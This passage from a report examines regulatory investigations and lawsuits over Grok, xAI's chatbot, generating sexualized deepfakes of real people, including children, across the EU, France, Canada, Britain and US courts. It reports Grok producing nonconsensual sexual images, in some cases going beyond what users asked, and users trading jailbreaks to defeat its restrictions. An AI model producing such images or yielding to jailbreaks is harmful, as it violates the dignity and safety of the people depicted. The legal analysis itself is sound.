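The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, three days after the letter. X is a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies Articles 34 and 35 as the central provisions, which require such platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Bitdefender's *EU Opens Probe into Grok Image Manipulation and X's Recommender System* adds Article 42, which covers reporting. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

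Part of the case concerns what X did before it released the image tools. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that X may have had to send the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying any Grok function that would critically change the platform's risks. Whether X sent this assessment is easier to establish than whether a filter was good enough.

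Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined all three of X's annual risk assessments and found that none mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed, even if X were to object that xAI ran it as a separate service. The argument seems clearly right for the @Grok account, which posts pictures on X itself. The standalone app is harder to bring within X's duties, and the Commission has limited its investigation to Grok's functions on X.

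The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. Vergnolle warns that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA here, where the illegality of the material is "least in doubt", it will struggle with harder subjects such as disinformation. This overstates how simple the case is, because Vergnolle treats the estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children as a count of CSAM, although it includes any child in a swimsuit, and most of the other pictures showed adults. But the Commission does not have to prove that each image was illegal. X may have breached the DSA if it never assessed the risk of an image editor used by millions of people, whatever the exact number of illegal images.

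The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, more than three months before the surge, partly because of antisemitic posts. On 5 December it fined X €120 million, but for deceptive design, opaque advertising and poor access to data for researchers, according to IT-Online. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply with the DSA. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) does not link the plan to sexual images, and the plan seems to belong to the earlier case.

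The US government has since joined X's attempt to overturn the €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less. This pressure makes any new fine politically riskier, but there is no direct evidence that it has delayed the Grok decision, and the Commission took two years to reach its first decision against X.

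### Ireland's data regulator and police

X's European company is based in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads oversight of its compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The commission opened an inquiry in February under section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, covering four articles of the GDPR. Articles 5 and 6 require a company to process personal data fairly and with a lawful basis, Article 25 requires it to design privacy into its products, and Article 35 requires an assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

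The companies may be most vulnerable under Article 35. The Canadian investigation had already found gaps in their privacy assessments, including xAI's omission of @Grok. If they gave European users no better protection, the Irish commission can rely on a documented failure instead of estimates of how many pictures there were. The commission does not appear to have announced a decision.

Irish police pursued users instead. By 14 January they were investigating 200 reports of child sexual abuse images made with Grok. By 3 March they had 244 investigations, although only about half concerned child abuse material. The attorneys general had asked xAI to report offenders to the authorities. The Irish caseload suggests that this would create a lot of work in the United States, since Ireland has fewer people than South Carolina.

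### The criminal case in Paris

French prosecutors moved fastest because they already had a case open. They had been investigating X since receiving two complaints about its algorithm on 12 January 2025 (Hendrix 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). In November they expanded the investigation to include posts in which Grok questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. On 2 January 2026, government ministers and two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, reported the sexual deepfakes, and the prosecutors added the reports to the existing case that day. They noted that the offense carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

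Investigators searched X's Paris office on 3 February, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. Beccuau (2026), the Paris public prosecutor, announced the search and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. At this stage Beccuau described the approach as "constructive" and said it aimed to make X comply with French law. X denied wrongdoing and called the search "staged", and Musk called it a "political attack".

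The prosecutors later alleged that Grok had let users make sexualized images of minors and of victims of a fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana. They said experts had told them that safeguards could have prevented this, as Emirates 24|7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* reported. In March they alerted the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They suggested that someone might have orchestrated the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X*.

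The first allegation is well supported, because other companies' chatbots refused the requests that Grok accepted. The second would be far harder to prove. X announced record engagement on 6 January, and its owner benefits when the company looks popular, but that benefit is not evidence of a plan, and the prosecutors have not published any.

Euronews' *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the U.S. Justice Department did not want to cooperate with the French investigation, which it regarded as interference in an American company protected by the First Amendment. This objection is stronger against the original complaint, about how X's algorithm ranks political speech, than against the charges about sexual images of children. Because the French combined all these matters in one case, Musk can more easily present the whole case as political.

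Musk did not appear on 20 April. The interview was voluntary, so he faced no penalty, and the prosecutors said his absence would not stop them. On 6 May they handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. Beccuau listed nine groups of offenses, including complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors, distributing sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented, and denying crimes against humanity. She asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In French law, formal investigation means that a judge has found serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but the suspect may never face trial. If Musk ignores a summons from the judges, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into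 Elon Musk and X* (2026).

The judges had apparently not placed Musk under formal investigation by late August. Noude (2026) reported then in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, the head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was calling for them to do so in a book due out on 2 September. Prosecutors do not usually argue for this in a book while judges are considering it, and Musk's lawyers could use the book to support the claim that the case is political.

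A French court could fine X up to €300,000 for the deepfake offense, five times the maximum for a person but negligible for a company of X's size. The threat to executives is more serious, because the charges carry prison sentences and a French warrant could make it risky for Musk to travel in Europe. The 35 attorneys general named only the company in their letter, although the Consumer Federation of America had asked American authorities to hold individuals at xAI accountable.

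### Canada's privacy findings

Canada is the only country whose regulator has finished its investigation. In June the Privacy Commissioner found that X and xAI had broken the federal privacy law, mainly because they let people alter photographs of others without any process for obtaining consent. Under that law, the commissioner cannot fine a company and must go to the Federal Court for a binding order. When xAI refused to suspend Grok Imagine, the commissioner settled for outside audits and regular statistics.

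The result was modest, but it included a way to check whether the safeguards last, which the attorneys general had left out of their main demands. The findings also record what the companies had and had not assessed, and when they say they learned of the abuse. Regulators elsewhere and American plaintiffs can use these findings, even though the commissioner had no power to punish anyone.

### New offenses for people who make the images

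Britain extended its criminal law to users on 6 February, when it became a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. Parliament had already passed this offense in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and ministers promised on 12 January to bring it into force. The offense covers images that nobody shares, whereas the crime in the US Take It Down Act requires publication or a threat to publish.

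The new offense does not apply to pictures people made during the surge, because it was not yet in force. It also does not cover the software used to make them. The government said it planned to ban nudify tools as well. In September Ofcom gave technology companies a matter of weeks to introduce protections against the spread of deepfakes and other illegal intimate images.

In April 2026, members of Canada's parliament addressed the bikini pictures by amending Bill C-16, a wide-ranging criminal justice bill, to cover AI-generated intimate images, including "nearly nude" ones. Andrew Lawton, a Conservative, proposed the change. Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party wanted the bill to also cover pictures that put people in "sexualized or humiliating contexts", such as pictures showing them in transparent swimwear or with blood and bruises, but the members voted that down.

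The amended bill's phrase "nearly nude" comes much closer than US federal law to what the attorneys general wanted xAI to block, though their letter also covered suggestive poses, which the bill does not mention. Gazan's wording would have covered more of what Grok's users did to women, but "humiliating" is vague for a criminal law, and a judge would have had to decide whether it covered satire of a politician. It is safer for a company to apply such a broad rule to its own product than for a state to apply it to a person who could go to prison.

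### The European ban on nudify tools

The EU banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The ban also covers CSAM. Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July, added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it has applied since 2 December. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

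The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explained that the provisional deal banned two kinds of system from the market: those whose purpose is to create such images, and those that a company offers without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. Grok has many other purposes, so whether the ban applies to it would depend on xAI's safety measures. Regulators could compare them with those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's chatbot, all of which refused the requests that Reuters' reporters made in January.

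The ban is stronger than the attorneys general's main demand because it is binding and covers Grok's app and website as well as X. But it is weaker in that it probably wouldn't cover most of the January images, because a picture of a woman in an opaque bikini shows no intimate parts.

Enforcement has started slowly. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard appeared to be a checkbox for users to confirm consent. Mantzarlis's team tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free.

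The test suggests that those sites had no means of telling whether a person was real or had agreed, but it does not prove that they broke the new law, because the woman in the picture did not exist. The first day is also too early to judge a ban that national authorities have to enforce. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The Commission began with larger companies, and on 2 December it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading.

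### Speed and durability

The table shows the number of days since 31 December, when the surge began. It gives both dates if a regulator wrote to X before opening a formal case.

| Who acted | Days to first step | Legal force | Target | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | 2 | Criminal law | Platform, companies and executives | Judges investigating since May |
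| Ofcom (UK) | 5; formal case after 12 | Fines up to 10% of revenue | Platform | Open in October, after narrowing |
| Japan's Cabinet Office | 9 | None | Platform | No reply in the first week |
| Indonesia | 10 | Block | Model | Lifted after 22 days |
| Malaysia | 11 | Block | Model | Lifted after 12 days |
| Philippines | 16 | Block | Model | Lifted after 5 days |
| 35 US attorneys general | 23 | None | Model, platform and users | No published answer |
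| European Commission, DSA case | 26 | Fines up to 6% of turnover | Platform | Undecided |
| Information Commissioner (UK) | 34 | Fines up to 4% of turnover | Model and platform | No announced decision |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Opened in February | Fines up to 4% of turnover | Platform | No announced decision |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Findings in June | Findings only | Model and platform | Breach found; audits promised |

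The attorneys general were slower than most of the governments that could act without gathering evidence first. xAI made both of its main changes, the paywall of 9 January and the block of 14 January, before the letter, so the letter could not have influenced them. By 14 January, Britain had opened a formal case, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and French prosecutors had taken up the matter. Those governments could have influenced xAI's changes, but it is impossible to say how much each contributed, because xAI also faced worldwide press coverage, criticism from US senators and California's investigation at the same time.

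Foreign law affected what X promised. Part of its 14 January announcement applied only in places where revealing pictures of real people are illegal, which included Britain but perhaps not the United States, where lawyers were still arguing about whether the law covered bikini images. Countries with a clear statute therefore got a stronger promise, although X did not entirely keep it.

The blocks took effect quickly, but governments lost their leverage once they lifted them. None of the three governments seems to have published a test that Grok had to pass, or a rule for blocking it again if it failed. A fine may come long after the victims needed help, but it can make a company keep its filters in place, because a second breach could cost more. In its filing for a stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses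 promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). That sum suggests that the company took the investigations and lawsuits more seriously than Musk did in his public remarks, although it is small compared with what SpaceX and its rivals spend on AI.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously. The criticism is fair for the pictures on X, because the Commission already had the power to order interim measures in urgent cases and does not appear to have used it in January, when @Grok was posting thousands of sexualized images an hour. But the DSA case concerns Grok only as a part of X. The new ban applies to the tool wherever people use it, and authorities can act without waiting for another surge. The Commission's draft guidelines on applying the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, and no European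 authority has yet said publicly whether Grok's safeguards are enough to comply with the ban.

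## Victims, a city and xAI go to court, January to September 2026

While regulators were still investigating, some of the people in Grok's pictures sued, as did the city of Baltimore. xAI also sued a user, one of the victims and the state of Minnesota. By early October 2026 judges had decided which courts should hear some of these cases, whether victims could stay anonymous and whether Minnesota could enforce a new law. None of the reported rulings settled whether xAI is liable for the images.

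### Ashley St. Clair's suit

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York state court on 15 January, eight days before the attorneys general sent their letter. Her law firm, C.A. Goldberg, accuses the company of creating and spreading sexually explicit deepfakes of her. NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company* reports that she wants damages for emotional distress and other claims, and an order to stop xAI from allowing more such pictures. She also argues that Grok is a product that is "unreasonably dangerous as designed" and a public nuisance, a legal term for a harm to the community at large.

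xAI responded the same day. It moved her case to federal court in Manhattan and sued her in the Northern District of Texas for breach of contract. The company's user agreement requires people to sue it in federal court in Texas, and xAI says St. Clair broke that agreement by suing in New York.

The New York judge refused to issue an emergency order against xAI but told the company to explain why the court should not grant one later. The judge also asked why the case should not go to Texas, Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

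St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the countersuit was "really just ridiculous", because she was suing over pictures made of her without her consent, not over her own use of X. But she had used Grok, at least to ask it to take the pictures down. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports that her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, argued the court should void the contract because St. Clair had little choice, given "the implicit threat" that Grok would leave the images online and perhaps make more.

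Many other victims could face the same problem. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself in a thread may well begin by telling Grok to remove it, and if that counts as accepting xAI's terms, she may have given up the right to sue near home. Federal courts usually enforce such a clause once they find a valid contract, so a victim's best chance of avoiding it is to show that she never really agreed to the terms.

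St. Clair has so far lost that argument in New York. The judge ordered the case transferred to Texas and in July refused to pause the transfer while she asked the federal appeals court to intervene. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that the judge held St. Clair had not shown she was likely to succeed in the appeals court. No decision by that court has been found.

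xAI's own suit against her was still alive in August. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) records that she had asked the Texas court in April to dismiss it as "jurisdictional bullying". xAI answered that she had broken the terms she signed and that the dispute belonged in Texas, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported. The judge in that case is Reed O'Connor, who has owned stock in Tesla, Musk's car company. Fortune notes that O'Connor has sometimes declined to withdraw from cases involving X and has stepped aside at least once.

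### The proposed class action in San José

Four people are suing xAI in federal court in San José, California, over sexualized pictures of themselves. They want to represent everyone in a similar position, which a judge would have to approve.

KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* sets out the three plaintiffs' allegations. A South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered it and published the result. An Ohio plaintiff posted a photograph on New Year's Day, and Grok published at least six altered versions over the next two days. The third plaintiff, a New Jersey man, had posted a shirtless picture, although some reports describe all three plaintiffs as women. All three reported the images to X.

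The complaint does not allege that the fourth plaintiff uses X. She learned in February that police had arrested her father on charges involving CSAM, and she alleges that he used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. Nobody shared those images on X, so her claim concerns what Grok made in private, while the other three plaintiffs' claims concern pictures that the @Grok account published.

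xAI wanted the plaintiffs to give their real names. On 30 July the court refused, finding that they reasonably feared harm and retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. American courts normally expect people to sue under their own names. In a case like this one, though, publicity could lead strangers to look for the pictures or make new ones, and some victims would rather drop a good claim than risk that.

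The parties next disputed whether the case belonged in Texas. X's terms have directed users to sue in the state's northern district since November 2024. xAI said the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about updated terms and kept using their accounts, and that three judges in the same California district had already enforced the clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that the New Jersey man joined in 2009, when the terms had no provision binding users to later revisions. X's headquarters in Bastrop, Texas, are outside the district named in its terms, and the law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that the company was engaged in "a form of judge shopping".

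xAI also asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to pause the case during related criminal proceedings, apparently those against the fourth plaintiff's father. Pitts refused on 28 September either to pause the case or to send it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported.

Another San José judge had rejected a similar request from xAI six weeks earlier, in a privacy case unrelated to sexual images. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* explains that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen gave the user conspicuous enough notice of the terms to form a contract. Goldman called courts "inconsistent" on whether online terms bind people and said much depends on the design of the screen. The New York and California rulings don't necessarily conflict, since St. Clair and the other plaintiffs may have seen different screens. A victim who has never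 used X or Grok should have the best chance of suing at home.

### The Tennessee teenagers and other suits over images of children

On 16 March three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California. They allege that someone used Grok to turn pictures of them into CSAM without their knowledge, and they hold xAI responsible for creating it. They seek damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images.

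By July more people had joined what appears to be the same class action against xAI and Stability AI. The new plaintiffs say people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). Stability AI developed the open-weight Stable Diffusion models and cannot see or block what people do with copies they download and run themselves. xAI runs Grok on its own computers and can do both, so a defense that works for Stability AI may not work for xAI.

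In August, another proposed class action made the more serious allegation that xAI trains Grok on abusive images Grok has made, which then helps it make more of them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, xAI would find it much harder to describe the images as its users' content, because the company would have kept them and used them in its own product. The plaintiff would probably need internal records to prove it, and courts usually make a company hand those over only if the case survives an early motion to dismiss.

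Neither case has produced a ruling on xAI's responsibility. In Britain, Labour MP Jess Asato sued the company on 3 June for misuse of private information over fake sexualized images of her. Her claim is under English privacy law, so Section 230 does not block it.

### Baltimore's consumer protection suit

The Mayor and City Council of Baltimore sued on 24 March in the city's circuit court, under a local ordinance against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The defendants are X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX, which acquired xAI after the surge. The city wants a jury trial, a penalty for each violation and an order to stop the practices. It also wants the companies to repay consumers and give up their profits from the conduct.

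In its deception claim, the city alleges that the companies promised safety and then broke their own rules through Grok. In its published rules, X promised "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and allowed only consensual nudity. The city also quotes written testimony that Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, gave the US Senate in January 2024. She wrote that X's policy on children could cover computer-generated images, and that its ban on nonconsensual nudity included pictures of one person's face on another's nude body.

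That testimony helps the city because it shows that X had thought about fake images before Grok could make any. It is less useful as evidence of consumer deception, because few consumers read Senate testimony. The published rules are better evidence because every user can read them. Baltimore's argument is weaker when it treats @Grok's post about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the companies, because the chatbot wrote the post.

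For its unfairness claim, which does not depend on any promise, Baltimore argues that people can't reasonably avoid the harm because Grok can make a picture of them without their participation or knowledge. The city also argues that the January paywall turned a widely abused feature into something the companies could sell. It presents Musk's bikini picture, on which he commented "Perfect", as marketing for the editing tool.

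To bring its claims under a consumer law, the city describes X's users as consumers whom the companies exposed to illegal pictures and whose own photographs were at risk. But its figures for local harm are weak. The city applied a national average to its population to estimate that 175,000 to 180,000 residents had X accounts, and it assumes that all of them either saw such pictures or risked appearing in them. To collect penalties for each violation, it would need to show what happened to people in Baltimore. No ruling in the case is known.

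### xAI sues a user

In July xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate CSAM. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was at the same time defending itself against plaintiffs who argue that xAI is responsible. In Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), Mike Masnick was scathing about this and recalled that Musk had joined in the trend.

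The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a court can hold both a user and a company responsible for the same harm. The suit also lets xAI present itself as wronged by a customer. But to win, xAI would have to prove that Grok made the images, and plaintiffs in other cases could use that proof against it.

Suing a user is slow and expensive, so xAI mostly relies on closing accounts and reporting people. It told the court in the Minnesota case that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts over child-exploitation images and made 73,604 reports to the national clearinghouse, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. These are the most detailed figures available on xAI's response to the attorneys general's demand that it suspend and report offenders, but they do not cover people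 who made nonconsensual images of adults.

### Is a Grok picture the company's content or the user's?

Section 230 could defeat most of these claims, but only if Grok's pictures count as users' content rather than xAI's own. No court in these cases is known to have ruled on that question.

St. Clair's lawyers argue in their complaint that what Grok generates and publishes "is xAI's own creation". Baltimore argues that the model's design determines the image more than the user's few words do, so Grok "functions as the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool".

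xAI's best answer is that Grok did what somebody asked. A request to undress a woman already contains what makes the picture unlawful, and the user chose both the victim and the alteration. xAI could therefore say that Grok did not materially contribute to the illegality and only carried out the user's idea. This is weakest where Grok went further than the request, as it did with the topless videos of Taylor Swift. It also doesn't deal very well with ordinary requests, because a request to undress someone is just a sentence until software turns it into a picture.

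A design-defect claim may avoid the question of authorship. The plaintiff argues that the company built a dangerous product when it could have built a safer one, and that the harm was foreseeable. In 2021 the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states allowed such a suit over a Snapchat filter that showed a user's speed. The parents who sued were challenging Snap's design, not anything a user had said. Rival chatbots' refusals are good evidence that Grok could have been designed more safely. But courts disagree about whether software counts as a "product", and xAI can blame people who deliberately got around its filters. The plaintiffs could reply that undressing people was a normal use of the tool, since so many users did it simply by asking.

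Deception claims depend even less on who made the picture, because the company itself made the promises. xAI might object that Baltimore is really trying to punish X for failing to remove users' posts, and that Section 230 protects X from such claims. That objection applies poorly to pictures posted by the @Grok account, which the company controls.

A company that loses a deception claim can stop making the misleading promise and leave its product unchanged. To make xAI change Grok itself, a government would do better to prove that the practice is unfair or the design is defective, or to rely on a statute that bans the function.

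### Minnesota bans the function

Minnesota passed such a statute in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which draws on CBS Minnesota reporting, says the state senate approved it unanimously, all but one House member supported it, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May.

Since 1 August, website operators, software developers and others have been barred from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report, calls this the first such ban in the country.

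The Minnesota law applies to whoever provides the tool, even if the user never shares the picture. If a man uses the Grok app to undress a colleague in a photo, the company that let him do it could owe the state up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can also sue for damages.

xAI sued the state in the last week of July and on 29 July asked for an emergency order to keep the law from taking effect three days later. Minnesota's lawyers replied that the company had caused the emergency by waiting. Judge Donovan Frank agreed and refused the order, writing that a delay of nearly three months after the signing "suggests that harm is not immediate". Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) sums up his point as a question about why the company had waited three months if the law was so urgent.

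Masnick, who wrote the article, found this reasoning a bit odd, since xAI faced enormous penalties from the first day and last-minute challenges to such laws are not rare. But he also saw a weakness in xAI's position, because the company had told the court it had "no practical choice" but to restrict Grok's image editing when the law took effect, yet two days later it had announced no restrictions.

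On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. He held that xAI had not shown likely irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* adds that he reached the conclusion about the balance of harms "without hesitation", because of the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualized images. Neither ground required him to decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

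The US Justice Department had sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026), which cites Politico. It isn't clear whether the task force that Trump had ordered to challenge state AI laws handled the case. The department's support did not persuade Frank, but it means a state with a similar law may have to argue against both the company and the federal government.

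xAI appealed, disputing that it had delayed and telling the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, suspended the law for the duration of the appeal. It did so in a single sentence without reasons. The judges may have thought the law was probably unconstitutional, or they may have thought only that the penalties were too large to leave in force while they considered it. Minnesota says it will keep defending the law.

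### The free-speech arguments

xAI calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", and both adjectives have legal consequences. When a government restricts speech because of what it depicts, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that it has a compelling reason and has restricted no more speech than necessary. A law is overbroad if it reaches a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately ban.

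According to TechSpot, the company's examples include pictures of shirtless men, harmless swimwear edits and satire. One is an AI-generated picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. Whether the law covers that picture depends on how courts read "realistic" and "intimate body part". Nobody would mistake it for a real event, but a court could call it realistic if it looks like a photograph, and a sumo wrestler's costume exposes much of the body. Political satire has strong First Amendment protection, so this example helps xAI much more than an ordinary undressing request would.

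Some critics of nudify tools agree with the company about the law. Masnick, who has little sympathy for Musk, argues that the law isn't limited to images made without consent and could penalize a company for letting someone edit a photograph of *themselves*. He points to the Minnesota Supreme Court's ruling upholding the state's earlier law on intimate images. The court accepted that the earlier law punished protected speech but held it narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny. That law punishes a person who intentionally shares a private image when they know or should know that the person shown did not consent, and it has exceptions for purposes such as news reporting. In Masnick's view, the legislature had clear instructions for writing a valid law and ignored them.

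The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill in February and later opposed the law. It believes the First Amendment protects the creation of technology that can alter or "nudify" photographs, but also recognizes that making and sharing such pictures without consent can harm people. The group had hoped for a remedy similar to the one for defamation, and said the final version "does not strike that balance".

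xAI calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 of these images would face $50 billion in penalties if a court imposed the maximum for every image, which might never happen. xAI also says the law imposes strict liability with no safe harbor, so a company with an excellent filter would still be liable for each failure. A cautious company might respond by blocking all photo editing of people in Minnesota, including lawful edits.

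In its main reply, Minnesota told the appeals court that it had acted against a "staggering amount" of CSAM from products like Grok Imagine. This is a strong reason to regulate the tools, since the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, but it doesn't justify the whole law, which mostly covers images of adults. xAI's account of its own safeguards can also help the state's case. If Grok's protections are as rigorous as the company says, Grok should seldom produce an illegal image and the law should cost xAI little. If Grok would still produce 100,000 of them, the filters don't work and the public needs the law's protection.

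That reply is persuasive about Grok, but the law also applies to every other editing tool. Its most serious flaw seems to be the lack of an exception for consent, because the state has no obvious reason to stop adults from making nude pictures of themselves. Courts do not strike down a whole law because a few of its applications are invalid, though, so xAI has to show that the invalid applications are substantial and not merely imaginable. The legislature could also fix most of these problems by adding exceptions for consent and satire and some protection for companies that take reasonable precautions. The European Union's ban already allows for consent and reasonable safety measures.

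### What the rulings mean for the other states

The Minnesota case makes a new nudification law look risky in the short term for a state that wants to enforce what the 35 attorneys general asked for. An existing consumer protection law is safer because it does not single out a type of picture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, reported the first state lawsuits in November.

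A state also avoids some of the problems private plaintiffs have had. It never accepted X's terms by clicking "Got it", so they should not force it to sue in Texas, and a company usually can't move a state's suit to federal court if all the claims are under state law. The state sues in its own name, so a victim can help without becoming a plaintiff. She may still have to give evidence about a picture, but the state can build much of its case from company records and its own tests.

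Getting a court order quickly will remain difficult. St. Clair asked for an emergency order in January, while Grok was still making sexualized pictures of real people, and did not get it. A judge considering an order looks at what the company is likely to do next, and xAI can point to the sharp fall in such images on X since then. A state would need recent tests of Grok, preferably ones that measure how often it fails, because a handful of bad pictures from January would not show that the danger continues.

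The scope of the demand is another difficulty, because the attorneys general wanted xAI to block bikini pictures and suggestive poses as well as nudity. The Minnesota law may cover some swimwear pictures, at least on xAI's reading, and that breadth is one reason it is vulnerable. A court is more likely to order a company to stop making fake nudes of people who have not consented than to stop making suggestive pictures of them. The states may get more from a settlement, because a company can agree to limits that a judge could not impose after a trial.

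## Oregon and Virginia sue, November 2026

On 23 November 2026, exactly ten months after the letter, two of the attorneys general who had signed it sued the companies. Dan Rayfield of Oregon filed in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland, and Jay Jones of Virginia filed in a state court in Richmond. They coordinated their separate complaints, and Stanciuc reports that both states hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

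Oregon sued SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies named SpaceX Super Intelligence, the new name for xAI. Virginia sued largely the same companies. Neither state seems to have sued Musk, although The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia accuses him of leading the decision to use sexual content as a selling point for Grok. In October, SpaceX had told investors in a securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action.

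### Safeguards that the companies promised

Both states sued under their consumer protection laws, Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act and the Virginia Consumer Protection Act. Their main shared claim is that the companies misrepresented how safe Grok and X were. Both cite X's stated "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and Oregon also cites xAI's written rules against exploiting children.

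Oregon argues that those assurances were false because Grok lacked protections that the state considers standard in the industry. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists these as adequate red-teaming (testing a system before release by trying to make it misbehave), filters on requests and results, independent evaluation, and effective monitoring of the methods people used to get around restrictions. Both states also use the CCDH's estimate of three million sexualized images.

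The companies can answer that a rule against something is not a promise that it will never happen. They could also call "zero tolerance" puffery, meaning sales talk too vague to rely on. The states' best reply is probably that X was slow to remove the sexualized images of children that the CCDH found. Leaving such an image up for a week is hard to reconcile with zero tolerance, though some of the images may have been too innocent to break any rule.

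Rayfield went further in public, accusing the company of lying about "non-existent safety measures". Grok refused some requests even in early January, so the allegation that its safeguards were inadequate is easier to defend than the claim that it had none.

### The January announcements

Virginia also calls X's public statements in January, after the surge, about blocking revealing edits of real people "false, deceptive or misleading", according to the Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The state says this is because people could still make such pictures in Grok's app and on its website. It adds that users openly traded "jailbreaks", requests written to defeat a model's restrictions, and that the companies were slow to close the loopholes.

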